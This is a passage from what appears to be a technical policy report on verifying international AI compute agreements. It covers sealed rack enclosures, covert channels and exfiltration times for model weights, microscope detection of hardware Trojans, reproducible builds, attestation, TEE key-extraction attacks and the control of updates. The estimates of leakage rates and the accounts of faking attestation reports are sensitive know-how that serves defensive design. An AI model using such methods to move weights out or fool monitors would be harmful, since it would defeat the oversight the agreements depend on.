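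Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token can still get through, based on tests by Rinberg and colleagues on one 30-billion-parameter model. That model chooses from 151,936 tokens, so without any check each token could carry about 17 bits. The remaining 0.1 bits may shrink further, because Cankaya and colleagues report that the same hardware and software already give identical results when they process requests in batches of the same size. The Prover would have to log the hardware, software and batch size for every job.

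Some outputs, such as chip temperatures and fan speeds, can't be recomputed because they vary from day to day, so the agreement has to limit how many of them may leave the enclosure. Harack and colleagues also say that their scheme is not sufficient on its own when a model uses the internet, because the model can then send and receive data through outside tools.

The Prover can also send data by faking breakdowns. Cutting off an answer of up to 8,000 tokens at a chosen point conveys as many as 13 bits. Llama 3's hardware faults occurred at a rate of about one per rack per month, so a Prover that faked many more would start to look suspicious.

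### How long a model would take to leave

The time it takes to send a model out through a channel is the model's size in bits divided by the channel's speed. The table covers models of 70 billion and 1 trillion parameters, which take up 70 gigabytes and 1 terabyte at 8 bits per parameter. It assumes that each of the rack's 72 chips produces 2,000 tokens a second, the rate Cankaya and colleagues use, and that each token travels with about 200 bytes of packaging. It also assumes that the Prover controls every output, runs the rack at full load and loses no data to errors.

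| Route | Speed | 70 GB model | 1 TB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link capped at the rack's ordinary chat traffic | 230 Mbit/s | 41 minutes | 10 hours |
| Tokens that nobody recomputes, without packaging | 2.4 Mbit/s | 2.6 days | 38 days |
| Radio from memory chips, through concrete | 100 kbit/s | 65 days | 2.5 years |
| Tokens that the Verifier can have recomputed | 14.4 kbit/s | 1.2 years | 18 years |
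| Side channels limited to 5 kbit/s | 5 kbit/s | 3.5 years | 51 years |

A cap on the link does very little by itself, because ordinary chat traffic is large enough to hide a model. Recomputation helps much more. It requires the Prover to store about 140 terabytes of traffic from the eight weeks between inspections, which is not much for a site with a rack this expensive.

The Prover can get the model out in less than eighteen years. Storing it at 4 bits per parameter halves the time. If 223 racks each send a different part of the 1-terabyte model, sending it out takes 29 days. For a site with 200,000 chips, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that it would take less than three days. Limits on leakage should therefore apply to the whole site as well as to each rack.

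The Prover may also be able to leave a forbidden model on the rack and take out only its answers. A page of text is about 24,000 bits, which would take less than two seconds to send at 14.4 kbit/s. Even if a digital perimeter makes a model hard to remove, it cannot prove that nobody trained or used a forbidden model.

The Verifier therefore also needs evidence about the work inside, such as the average power readings. Cankaya also suggests filling the machines' memory with random data from time to time, which would overwrite a hidden model, and then asking for samples to confirm that the data are there. He expects this to take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of racks and hours for the storage drives.

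### Leaks to the Verifier

The Verifier receives hashes, alarms and test results, and the Prover has to limit what each can carry. In Cankaya's scheme, the sensors that listen for hidden transmitters send the Verifier only an alarm. The checking facility is more dangerous because the Verifier controls machines there that process the Prover's models and data. Cankaya thinks a leak of even a few bits could matter.

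Harack and colleagues would send encrypted data to a neutral data centre for checking. Cankaya would put the checking facility inside the Prover's site, so that not even encrypted data leave. It would contain at least three machines, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. All would receive the same inputs, and the facility would release a result only if they agreed. This would protect the Prover's secrets better, but every site would need its own heavily guarded facility, and each facility would be another place where information could leak.

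Requiring the machines to agree before a result is released still leaves one way to leak information. The Verifier's machine can deliberately give a wrong answer, which blocks the result, and the Verifier learns something from the failure. Cankaya counts this as one bit per fault and wants the two sides to agree on a maximum number of faults. But the leak can be larger, because a machine that chooses which of 3,200 checks to spoil can send almost 12 bits. Releasing one verdict for the whole batch would reduce this to one bit, but would make it harder for an honest Verifier to find out which record was wrong.

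## Checking the hardware inside

The gateway and the sensors can do their jobs only if they match what the two sides agreed to install. Before anyone closes the shell, each side has to establish three things about the equipment inside:

- **The parts match the agreed design.** The Verifier worries about a gateway that leaves some traffic out of the record. The Prover worries about one that stores its data or shuts down on a secret signal.
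- **Nobody has added anything.** An extra chip the size of a grain of rice could be a transmitter or a way around the gateway.
- **The units in the rack are the ones that passed the tests.** A perfect test is worthless if somebody swaps the unit afterwards.

Boards and cables are the easiest parts to check. Engineers from both sides can compare a circuit board with photographs and a parts list, X-ray it for components hidden between its layers, and account for each of the rack's roughly 200 network and drive connections. Harack and colleagues think a Prover has ample tools for showing what equipment a data centre contains, because nuclear agreements have long relied on inspecting buildings and equipment. But to confirm that nobody has added anything, inspectors have to search every place where an addition could be.

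A device with its own secret key can prove its identity by signing a random number that the Verifier sends. Harack and colleagues suggest repeating this check, which they call a liveness ping, every few seconds so that nobody has time to swap or alter the device unnoticed. The pings are useless if the Prover has copied the key. AI chips also fail often, so a missed reply alone is weak evidence of tampering.

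Commercial buyers have a similar problem with deliveries. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) describes machines that will not start until customers enter a secret that only they and the manufacturer know. This helps against a thief who swaps the machine in transit, but not against a dishonest manufacturer.

### Why nobody can fully check a finished AI chip

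Inspectors cannot yet examine the inside of a leading AI chip without breaking it. The known method is to scan the chip's dozens of layers with a microscope, removing each one to reach the next. Harack and colleagues say it is unclear whether even this would work on a leading chip. Inspectors would also need the chip's design files to compare with the images, and a company like NVIDIA is unlikely to give those files to a foreign government.

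Harack and colleagues made this claim in July 2025, and better X-ray imaging could overturn it. In 2024, a team led by Switzerland's Paul Scherrer Institute used X-rays to image part of a modern processor at a resolution of 4 nanometres, fine enough to show individual transistors. However, the researchers first had to cut out a sliver a few thousandths of a millimetre wide. A leading AI chip covers about 800 square millimetres, enough for roughly 40 million such slivers. Infrared light is gentler and can pass through the silicon of some intact chips, but its wavelength is too long to show single transistors. A method that scanned whole chips at the resolution of the 2024 X-ray study would change much of what follows, so negotiators should check the state of the art again before relying on the claim.

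An alternative is to destroy a few chips and trust the rest. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one in a thousand finished devices in depth and imaging at least some of these. If a batch contains 1,000 bad chips, the sample has a 63% chance of including at least one. With 72 bad chips, enough for one rack, the chance falls to 7%, and with a single bad chip it is 0.1%.

As with break-ins, sampling works better against a cheat who needs thousands of modified chips than against a cheat who needs just one. Harack and colleagues warn that sampling is hopeless if one modified chip inside a pod's boundary can read the unencrypted data of all the others. An honest Prover faces this danger when its chips come from the Verifier's country.

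### How well microscopes find altered chips

These percentages assume that the microscope never misses anything. In 2023, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this assumption in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, using chips from four generations of manufacturing technology. Each generation is named by a number of nanometres (nm), and smaller numbers mean smaller features. The researchers looked for hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes to a chip's circuits. They assumed that the design was clean and that the attacker was the factory or somebody in the delivery chain.

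According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, Moos had designed the chips during his doctoral research, so the team had both the chips and their design files. Because nobody could alter the finished chips, Moos acted as the red team and made ten small changes to each chip's design file, so the two no longer matched. The blue team then had to find the mismatches without knowing what or where they were.

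The changes involved standard cells, the small blocks of transistors that each carry out a simple logical operation. The unused space on a chip contains filler cells, which do nothing. In some places the red team made it look as if the factory had replaced a filler cell with a working one, and in others as if it had replaced one working cell with another. In total, 40 of the 3.4 million cells differed from the design.

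The blue team proceeded as follows:

1. It milled and etched away the silicon on the back of each chip, because the cells are in the lowest layer. This destroys the chip.
2. It took several thousand pictures with an electron microscope and stitched them together.
3. It lined up the pictures with the design file, correcting for small distortions from the stitching.
4. To find added cells, software looked for tiny metal contacts in places where the design had only filler.
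5. To find replaced cells, software compared each cell with a reference image of the same type.

The results below give four added and six replaced cells per chip, but another of the researchers' slides swaps the two numbers.

| Generation | Cells on the chip | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
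| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms. Dust or debris affected 161 cells, and on the 28 nm chip a single hair could hide a whole row. Puschner and colleagues expect a better microscope and better software to improve the results, and Ruhr University Bochum says a clean room would also help.

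These results are encouraging for a small chip. The 28 nm chip took 36 hours to photograph and about four hours to analyse. Checking all 360 false alarms would take a person six hours at one minute each. A state could easily do this work for every chip design in the enclosure.

The method scales badly to AI chips. The blue team photographed less than one square millimetre of the 28 nm chip. At the same rates, an 800-square-millimetre chip would take one microscope almost three and a half years and produce about 300,000 false alarms. These figures cover only the lowest layers, and a leading AI chip has much smaller features. More microscopes would reduce the time, but the inspected chip would still be unusable afterwards.

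A real attacker would also be harder to catch than the red team, which picked its positions at random. Someone who had read the study would swap cells that look almost alike under the microscope rather than add new ones. If a factory made the same invisible change to every chip, imaging more samples wouldn't help. Trojans can even hide in a transistor's doping, the impurities that control how it conducts. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) cites work from 2013 that described this. A match under the microscope is therefore good evidence against a crude Trojan but weaker evidence against one that a state designed to pass the test.

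### Chips that both sides design and make

The alternative is to watch the chip being made. Harack and colleagues point out that for leading AI chips, this would expose trade secrets. No method yet exists for supervising production without revealing them, but if somebody found one, manufacturers could build trusted monitoring functions directly into the fastest chips.

An older manufacturing process makes this much easier. Many countries, including China, can make 40 nm chips, so there are fewer secrets to protect, and two rivals could each have a suitable factory. The results above suggest that 40 nm is also about the smallest process at which a university team could find every change. Harack and colleagues say the practical limits of checking finished chips still need research, and the study above is one of the few pieces of evidence on those limits.

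The two sides would probably agree on design code that describes what the circuit does. Software turns this code into a layout of millions of cells, and the factory turns the layout into a chip. Puschner and colleagues checked only the last step, from layout to chip. Someone who controlled the layout software could insert a Trojan, and this check would miss it because the chip would still match its layout. Baker and colleagues list the whole comparison, from a scanned chip back to its design code, as an open research problem.

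Aarne and Petrie describe how an international body could supervise the manufacture of guarantee processors:

- Factory machines would make only the agreed design, and a representative of the body would have to authorise any change.
- Cameras and staff from each major bloc would watch the work, and employees would undergo background checks.
- Somebody other than the manufacturer would test every chip.
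- The body would assign chips to testing facilities at random, and send them there in tamper-evident packaging.
- Customers would receive a random mixture of devices, so that nobody could arrange to buy a bad batch.
- Authorised teams, including intelligence agencies, would regularly try to defeat the whole process and earn rewards if they succeeded.

To get bad chips through these checks, an attacker would have to compromise several machines unnoticed, rig the random assignment so that the chips go to a testing facility it controls, and hope that none of them is sampled for imaging. With three facilities and a fair assignment, the chance that ten bad chips all went to the corrupt one would be about 1 in 59,000. Aarne and Petrie think such an attack would be extremely difficult, even for a small number of chips. This seems right for Trojans that the tests can detect, but an attacker with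 an undetectable Trojan wouldn't need to rig anything after the chip leaves the factory.

Petrie and Aarne also suggest making the factory's task harder by using a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose owner decides after delivery what its circuits will do by loading a configuration. The factory doesn't know which part of the chip will later hold the key or compute the hashes, so it doesn't know where to put a Trojan. The two sides can make the location even harder to predict by loading different configurations that do the same job. An FPGA's repeating structure also makes irregularities easier to spot. However, somebody could tamper with the configuration, so it needs the same protection as other code.

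All these methods make the hardware slower. Harack and colleagues expect the loss of speed to be greatest for AI chips and the network hardware that connects them, because these have improved the most in recent years. Petrie and Aarne would like a guarantee processor to be able to repeat the work of one of the 192 computing units on an NVIDIA Blackwell chip, to check the chip's results. This takes roughly 12 trillion calculations a second at 16-bit precision. One of NVIDIA's fastest 40 nm graphics chips, from 2010, performed about 1.6 trillion at higher precision. A chip that both sides can check may therefore be several times too slow for this job, in which case the designers would have to repeat less of the work.

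### Leaving the AI chip untrusted

The specification for the 72-chip rack avoids much of the problem by treating the AI chips as untrusted. This is possible because of a device that Petrie and Aarne call an interlock, which sits on the only path by which data and instructions can reach the AI chip and lets the guarantee processor watch or block them. The interlock treats the AI chip as a black box, so engineers can adapt it to a new AI chip with less help from the manufacturer.

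An interlock can also reveal what a group of chips is doing together. It can encrypt the data leaving each enclosure, while the guarantee processor controls which other devices get the keys. The processor can therefore identify which chips are able to communicate, and from that, how large the group is.

However, the interlock has to keep up with the chip, which gets harder the closer it sits to the chip. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its own memory, more than three times as much as with neighbouring chips. Petrie and Aarne would ideally give the guarantee processor access to one simple part of the path, such as a buffer where data wait briefly, and leave the fast, complicated work to other hardware. In an easier version, the processor would only read the buffer and not encrypt anything.

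For existing machines, they favour replacing the network card, which already sits between the chips and the wider network. In April 2025 they reported that Amazon was fitting its own cards to 72-chip racks. Amazon also uses such cards to isolate its cloud customers from one another. But a card that handles 800 gigabits a second is an advanced chip, which neither side could fully inspect. The two sides would have to trust a small block within the card and show that the rest of the card cannot bypass it.

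A boundary around the whole rack makes this much easier. If each of the 72 chips can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with its neighbours, their combined capacity is about two million times the 230 megabits a second of ordinary chat traffic that the gateway has to handle. Older, simpler chips could probably do the gateway's work. However, the Verifier can no longer see individual chips, and has to rely on power readings and repeated computations to find out what happened inside.

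Leaving the AI chips untrusted suits the Verifier better than the Prover. The gateway and shell can stop a hidden transmitter from reaching the outside, and the gateway might block a secret shutdown signal. Neither can stop a chip from switching itself off on a certain date or starting to make small errors after a year. A Prover that buys AI chips from its rival's country has to accept this risk, even if the enclosure is perfect. The interlock also cannot fully rely on what the chip reports about itself. Petrie and Aarne note that when an outside device reads a chip's memory, a sophisticated attacker may be able to fake the response in transit.

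### Measuring equipment in nuclear arms control

Rivals have had to share equipment before. Inspectors may want to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead before its owner dismantles it. Radiation readings can confirm this, but they also reveal design secrets. Engineers therefore developed information barriers, which take in the readings and show only a result, such as a green or red light.

Both sides have to trust the barrier. The host, who owns the warhead, has to certify that the equipment is safe and will not leak secrets. The inspectors have to authenticate it, which means confirming that it is genuine and that a green light really indicates a warhead. Whichever side has the equipment last could tamper with it after the other side's check. The host could rig the light, or the inspectors could add a hidden memory. One remedy is to bring several identical units, pick one at random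 for the measurement and let the other side take another apart.

*Vintage Electronics for Trusted Radiation Measurements and Verified Dismantlement of Nuclear Weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes a prototype built around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II home computer. The chip has only about 3,500 transistors, which are large enough to study under an ordinary microscope. Its manufacturers also had no idea decades ago that anyone would use it to inspect warheads, so they had no reason to sabotage it for that purpose. This argument is almost as useful as the chip's simplicity because it also applies to changes that a microscope would miss.

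Part of the idea carries over to AI. The two sides could buy ordinary FPGAs or security chips made before anyone proposed the agreement and randomly choose which ones go into enclosures. This approach would work best for slow jobs, such as storing the signing key or reading a temperature sensor.

But an AI enclosure differs from a warhead inspection in several ways:

- **Speed.** A 6502 handles 8 bits at a time, about a million times a second. It could not pass on more than 8 megabits a second even if it did nothing else. The rack's chat traffic is almost 30 times that, and a modern network card handles 100,000 times as much.
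- **Time.** A warhead measurement can be over in hours, with both sides in the room. The gateway has to work for years in the Prover's building.
- **The object inside.** A warhead cannot send the measuring equipment malicious data. A rack of AI chips can, and may be good at finding flaws in it.
- **Quantity.** A few sets of equipment can serve many warhead inspections. A site with 16,000 chips needs 223 gateways, plus spares, and old chips eventually run out.

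Nuclear arms control is therefore good evidence that rivals can agree on simple, slow equipment, but much weaker evidence that they can agree on fast equipment that one side keeps. Verification equipment can also take years to develop. According to Harack and colleagues, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles ultimately succeeded because of equipment that let the United States confirm that missiles leaving a particular Soviet facility complied. Engineers began developing this equipment years before the two countries signed.

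### The hardware verification facility

Both sides could test equipment in a hardware verification facility, a site they guard together, before it goes into an enclosure. Aarne and Petrie's independent testing facilities would do much of this testing for guarantee processors. Baker and colleagues also want small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure. These clusters could run the software that compares the images.

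Not every part of the rack needs the same treatment:

| Part | What both sides have to trust | Check |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, ordinary processors and switches | Nothing about their internal design | Count them, record their identities and look for extra parts |
| Optical splitters in the gateway | That they only divide the light | Look at them under a microscope |
| Gateway processors and the chip that holds the signing key | That they match the agreed design | Use older or jointly made chips, and destroy samples for imaging |
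| Sensors | That they measure what they claim to | Simulate break-ins, and let each side take samples home |
| Power supplies, pumps and pipes | That they contain no transmitter | X-ray them and cut samples open |

The facility could use the nuclear inspectors' method for the gateway. Suppose the manufacturer delivers ten identical gateways. The two sides choose one to install, using random numbers to which both contribute. Each side then takes three for destructive testing, and the last three become spares. A cheat who has altered one gateway has a 10% chance of getting it installed and a 60% chance of having it tested. Altering two lowers the chance of getting an altered gateway installed without detection to about 7%. If the cheat alters five or more, at least one is certain to be among the six tested.

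The chosen gateway then goes through ordinary functional tests. Afterwards, both sides record its key and physical fingerprint, seal it, and travel with it to the rack. They repeat the identity check before installing it. Both sides guard the spares together, because a side that controlled a spare alone could easily use it to bring in a doctored unit later.

Testing can still fail if someone alters all ten gateways in a way that the microscope cannot show, because any gateway chosen for the rack will be an altered one. Ordinary tests are unlikely to help, because a Trojan can stay inactive until it receives a particular input. If that input is a 64-bit number, trying every possibility at a billion a second would take almost 600 years. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* also cites work on a Trojan that activates as the chip ages, so a chip could pass when new and misbehave later.

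A design can also contain a flaw that both sides missed or one of them planted, and a chip that matches the design will have the same flaw. Ruiloba Portilla recommends keeping a root of trust as small and simple as possible, partly because hardware flaws are hard to patch.

A microscope's software could be rigged to hide a Trojan, so each side should bring its own microscope and do its own comparison. Neither then has to trust the other's result, but they need a rule for what happens when the results differ. Puschner and colleagues' false alarms show that the results will often differ even when nobody is cheating. If one side can reject a gateway because of a speck of dust, it can delay the agreement for as long as it likes, but if it has to accept the other side's explanation, the inspection gives little assurance. The agreement should therefore require the two sides to clean and photograph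 any suspicious spot again together, and to replace the whole batch if they still disagree.

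## Checking the code, keys and updates

Even if a gateway's chips match the agreed design, altered firmware could make it produce false records, for example by leaving out every tenth packet. Both sides therefore have to check the code in the gateway, the sensors, the processor that signs the reports and the machines that test the records. They don't need to check the software on the AI chips, because the specification treats those chips as untrusted.

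### From source code to a signed report

Engineers from both sides should read all of the source code (the version of a program that programmers write) and run their own analysis tools on it. An author can plant a flaw that looks like an honest mistake, and a reviewer can find a flaw and not report it. Either act may never be detected, which is another reason to keep the code short.

A compiler then translates the source into a binary, the form that the processor runs. Binaries are hard for people to read, so whoever runs the compiler could add something unnoticed. Reproducible builds let both sides detect such additions. Each side compiles the same source with the same tools and settings, which should give exactly the same binary, and they compare hashes of their binaries. If somebody has added even one instruction, the hashes differ.

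Two builds of the same code can also differ without any tampering, for example because the compiler inserts the date. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, says that fully reproducible builds are still not the norm. To make a build reproducible, developers have to fix the exact version of every tool and library. A common alternative is a trusted builder such as GitHub Actions, a service that compiles the code and certifies the result. GitHub is an American company, so China, for example, would be unlikely to trust its certification in an agreement with the United States.

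A rigged compiler is harder to catch, because it would add the same backdoor to both binaries and the hashes would match. To guard against this, each side can first build the agreed compiler from source, with each using a different compiler of its own. If the two resulting compilers produce the same binary from the gateway's source, a compiler backdoor could survive only if it was in the agreed compiler's source or in both sides' own compilers.

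The Prover may also have code that it refuses to show, such as the software that screens the Verifier's tests. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a way to certify such code without disclosing it. A builder program and an auditor program issue signed certificates that state which binary the source produced and whether it passed the agreed checks. Both programs run in protected areas of a processor, so the Verifier has to trust the processor instead of the Prover. This helps only if the Prover cannot tamper with the processor.

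Once the binary is on the device, secure boot controls whether it can start. A small program in permanent memory checks the signature on the first piece of firmware and runs it only if the signature is valid. That piece checks the next one, and so on up to the gateway program. If the Prover installs firmware of its own, the device won't start and its reports stop. However, anyone who obtains the firmware signing keys can get any code accepted.

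A distant Verifier can't see whether secure boot worked, so the device also measures the code it loads. It keeps a running value *M* in a register that software can extend but not overwrite. For each piece of code, it replaces *M* with

*M*′ = hash(*M*, hash(code))

The final value depends on every piece of code and on the loading order. With a good hash function, nobody can find other code that gives the same value, so doctored firmware shows up as a wrong measurement.

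It is easier to cheat by changing something that the measurement leaves out. According to Gloria Z, the security firm Trail of Bits emphasised this danger when it audited WhatsApp's design for private AI. If the measurement left out a setting that turns off recording, for example, a gateway with recording turned off would report the same value as one with it turned on. The measurement also covers only the code at start-up, so an attacker who exploits a flaw later can change what the device does without changing *M*. In both cases, the Verifier would have to rely on other evidence, such as random checks of the stored traffic.

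The device then signs the measurement, but its report covers only the measured program. Gloria Z points out that a server could run an approved program in one protected area and a forbidden one in another. She estimates that 1% of the computing power in a data centre with 10,000 chips could perform 10²⁴ operations, a limit in MIRI's proposed treaty, in about 100 days. The gateway's processor should therefore be able to run only one program.

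A signature also doesn't show when the device made the report. The Prover could save a report from an honest gateway, install different firmware and send the old report again. The usual defence, which *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) explains, is to require the signed report to include a new random number from the Verifier, called a nonce, which an old report would not contain.

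*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network that makes this check at start-up and about every 72 minutes after that. A machine gets the key to its encrypted disk only after it passes the start-up check.

Even with a nonce, the Prover can pass the challenge to a second, honest device and forward its answer. To rule this out, the Verifier has to know which device holds which key.

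### Where the keys come from

For Gloria Z, the hardest part of the technology to accept is that vendors control the secret keys in commercial processors. Anyone who has a copy of a chip's key, or can issue certificates for new keys, can in principle produce valid reports without the chip. AMD, Intel and NVIDIA are all American companies, so if the United States were the Prover, a foreign Verifier would have to trust that none of them had helped the US government.

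The enclosure's signing processor could generate its own key at the joint hardware verification facility. The private key would never leave the chip, and both sides would record the public key used to check its signatures. The main remaining danger is a rigged random number generator, whose designer could predict the key. Each side can therefore feed in its own secret random number, which the chip mixes with the generator's output. A designer from one side wouldn't know the other side's number, which they would need to predict the key.

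A physical unclonable function would remove the need for the generator. Somebody could still copy the measurements when the two sides first set up the device, so both would have to check the equipment used for that step.

An extracted key is dangerous because the Verifier never sees the device, only numbers that it checks mathematically. The Prover could put the key in an ordinary computer, which would answer every nonce with a signed report listing the approved code. Meanwhile, the real gateway could run any code or go unused. The reports would not reveal the substitution, so the Verifier would depend on inspections and separate sensors to discover it.

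The number of devices that one stolen key can fake depends on which keys the Verifier accepts. If it accepts keys from any genuine processor made by a given vendor, a key extracted anywhere in the world can make any number of false devices pass. If it accepts only the 223 gateway keys recorded for a site with 16,000 chips, a stolen key can impersonate only one gateway. The Verifier could also require every report to carry two signatures, from processors that the two sides designed separately, so that the Prover would have to break both designs.

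### The 2025 attacks on commercial processors

In 2025, researchers showed that extracting such keys can be cheap. They published three attacks on trusted execution environments (TEEs), the general name for enclaves and other protected areas in processors. TEEs include Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. All three attacks require physical access to the machine.

KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with British colleagues, says the attack's hardware costs less than €50. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) gives a single range of $50 to $1,000 covering both Battering RAM and WireTap. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) kept their cost under $1,000 by using second-hand equipment, whereas earlier work had cited about $170,000 for a comparable setup.

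| Attack | Systems affected | Equipment cost | Vendors' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon processors; AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Intel called it out of scope but pointed to a feature of newer Xeons that can help |
| WireTap | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon processors | Up to about $1,000 | Intel called it out of scope |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors; AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 processors; NVIDIA's confidential computing, indirectly | Under $1,000 | Intel did not change its position, and AMD planned no fix |

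TEE.fail is the most relevant to an enclosure. Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from a machine whose attestation status was fully up to date, and could then sign any report. They could also present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. This let them run AI workloads without any protection while passing the checks meant to guarantee it.

Intel said that its memory encryption was never meant to stop attackers with this kind of physical access, and that it did not plan to list WireTap and Battering RAM in the public catalogue of security flaws. It also said that an integrity feature on fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors can add protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the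 same reason for not planning a fix.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, explains that the design relies on whoever hosts the machine not to attack the hardware. This supports the vendors' view that the attacks confirm a limit they had already stated.

There was still no complete fix in 2026. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel says an update cannot change the memory encryption in current processors. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers waiting for a robust hardware fix unrealistic. An older version of SGX for personal computers resisted this type of attack, but Intel discontinued it, partly for performance reasons.

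Engineers have instead looked for ways to prove who controls a machine. In Sakurai's scheme, an organisation signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each processor it owns. Customers check the certificate along with the attestation, which adds about five milliseconds. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), which is still a draft, describes a similar scheme for Intel processors. Intel's tool makes these endorsements valid for five years by default, although a machine can change owners at any time. The draft recommends shorter periods.

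These certificates help a bank confirm that its data are in a reputable cloud company's building, but they don't help the Verifier, which already knows that the rack is in the Prover's building. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines, who are the attackers that matter most in an agreement between rivals. A registry run by the Proof of Cloud Alliance comes closer to what two states need. According to Sakurai, the Alliance's members can witness a machine's location in person, and adding a machine takes a majority vote. But a registry entry doesn't show what the host did to the machine after the witnesses left.

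Attestation designed for a trusted site therefore can't replace a physical barrier when the operator is the suspect. It is still useful inside a tamper-detecting shell, which can provide the physical protection that the vendors assume. The signing processor should also keep its keys and code on the chip. Sakurai notes that SGX and TDX hold the attestation key in main memory, where a physical attacker can reach it.

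### The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre

The United Kingdom spent years checking code from a supplier it didn't fully trust. Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, opened an evaluation centre in Banbury in November 2010 under arrangements with the British government, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018).

Huawei's British subsidiary owned the centre, and Huawei paid for it. Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems* says that the centre's experts were independent of the company and that the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre chaired the oversight board. The Shape of Code's *The 2019 Huawei cyber security evaluation report* (2019) quotes a general requirement that all staff hold Developed Vetting, the most thorough British security clearance.

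The reviewers could read Huawei's source code, but they had trouble showing that British networks were running it. In 2018, more than seven years after the centre opened, it had studied four products in depth. Capacity Media reports that the centre and Huawei had been able to repeatedly build one of them from source and match the distributed version. In 2019, according to IT World Canada, flaws in Huawei's build process still made it hard to tell whether the binaries in use came from the reviewed source.

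The board reported no material progress that year. Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) notes that the board could offer only "limited assurance" that the long-term risks were manageable, although it did not believe that the defects came from Chinese state interference. Huawei (2019) claimed the board's report confirmed that its equipment had no backdoors. The report could not confirm this, because reviewers can't rule out a backdoor in a binary by reading source code that may not match it.

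The board again gave only limited assurance in 2020. Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report* adds that Ernst & Young had audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters and found no major concern. The next report was more positive about the binaries. Capacity Media's *Try harder, disappointed UK cyber security report tells Huawei* says that Huawei had committed to matching binaries for official releases of all carrier products sold into the UK from December 2020. Total Telecom's *The good, the bad and the unclear* says that progress was as expected, but that the centre's work showed no overall improvement in Huawei's engineering quality during 2020. Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei* reports that the government then stopped publishing the annual reports, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the matching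 worked.

A gateway should be much easier to review, because its code can be far shorter than the code for a range of telecommunications products. The binaries could also be checked earlier. Huawei's equipment was already in British networks while the reviewers were struggling to match the binaries. For the rack, neither side should agree to close the shell until both have built the same binary from the source.

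Huawei also had a commercial reason to cooperate, and the review was not reciprocal. The Shape of Code, a personal blog, raises the possibility that the centre's real purpose was to find flaws that British intelligence could use for spying. It offers no evidence, but a Prover would have the same worry about a rival's reviewers.

### Updates and rollback

Both sides will have to repeat some of this work, because people keep finding flaws in code that has already passed a review. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* lists five rounds of security updates to SGX and TDX between February 2024 and February 2026. In each round, Intel publishes new reference data so that customers can distinguish updated machines from outdated ones. By default, however, Intel's service supplies these data only 12 months after the flaws become public. A Verifier that relied on the default in October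 2026 could still rate a machine without the February fixes as up to date.

This grace period is convenient for cloud companies, which may have many machines to update. Gloria Z argues that everyone should treat old versions as insecure as soon as a fix exists, and this is the better rule for an agreement between rivals.

Reproducible builds make updates less disruptive. *Attestable Audit* explains that when a vendor revokes a flawed version of its TEE, certificates issued under that version become invalid, and somebody has to repeat the build on an updated machine. If this produces the same binary, only the certificate changes and the device can keep running. Otherwise, the device needs the new binary too.

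The enclosure's firmware needs rules about who can approve a change. Under the flexHEG rule that any *k* of *n* parties must sign an update, *k* dishonest parties can install a harmful update, and *n* − *k* + 1 parties can block a useful one. For a fixed *n*, raising *k* by one means that a harmful update takes one more dishonest party and a veto takes one party fewer.

| Signatures required | Parties needed to install a harmful update | Parties needed to block a fix |
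|---|---|---|
| Either Prover or Verifier | 1 | 2 |
| Both Prover and Verifier | 2 | 1 |
| Any three of Prover, Verifier and three neutral states | 3 | 3 |
| Any four of the same five | 4 | 2 |

Requiring only three of the five signatures would let the three neutral states install code that both rivals had rejected. The Verifier and two neutral states could also force code onto a rack that holds the Prover's military secrets. Few governments would agree to this, so both rivals will probably insist on signing every update. Baker and colleagues also want several parties to approve any enforcement action, which would include an update that can shut the rack down.

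The Prover could reinstall an old version with a known flaw, and secure boot would accept it because both sides signed it when it was new. Rollback protection prevents this with a counter that can only go up. Every version has a number, and the device rejects any version numbered below the counter. If an update turns out to be faulty, the two sides can reissue the old code under a higher number, but both have to sign it again.

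The device can also derive its signing key partly from the firmware version, so that old firmware can't sign reports as if it were new. Sakurai notes that attestation keys on commercial processors already change with every firmware update. The two sides would have to record a new public key for each gateway after every update, which is tedious but not difficult.

### When an urgent fix meets a veto

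A security fix shows every reviewer where the flaw is. Until engineers install the fix, the Prover has the gateway and a good idea of how to attack it. If engineers install updates only at the joint visits every eight weeks, a fix waits four weeks on average. Remote updates would be faster, but the update channel would give attackers another digital interface to exploit.

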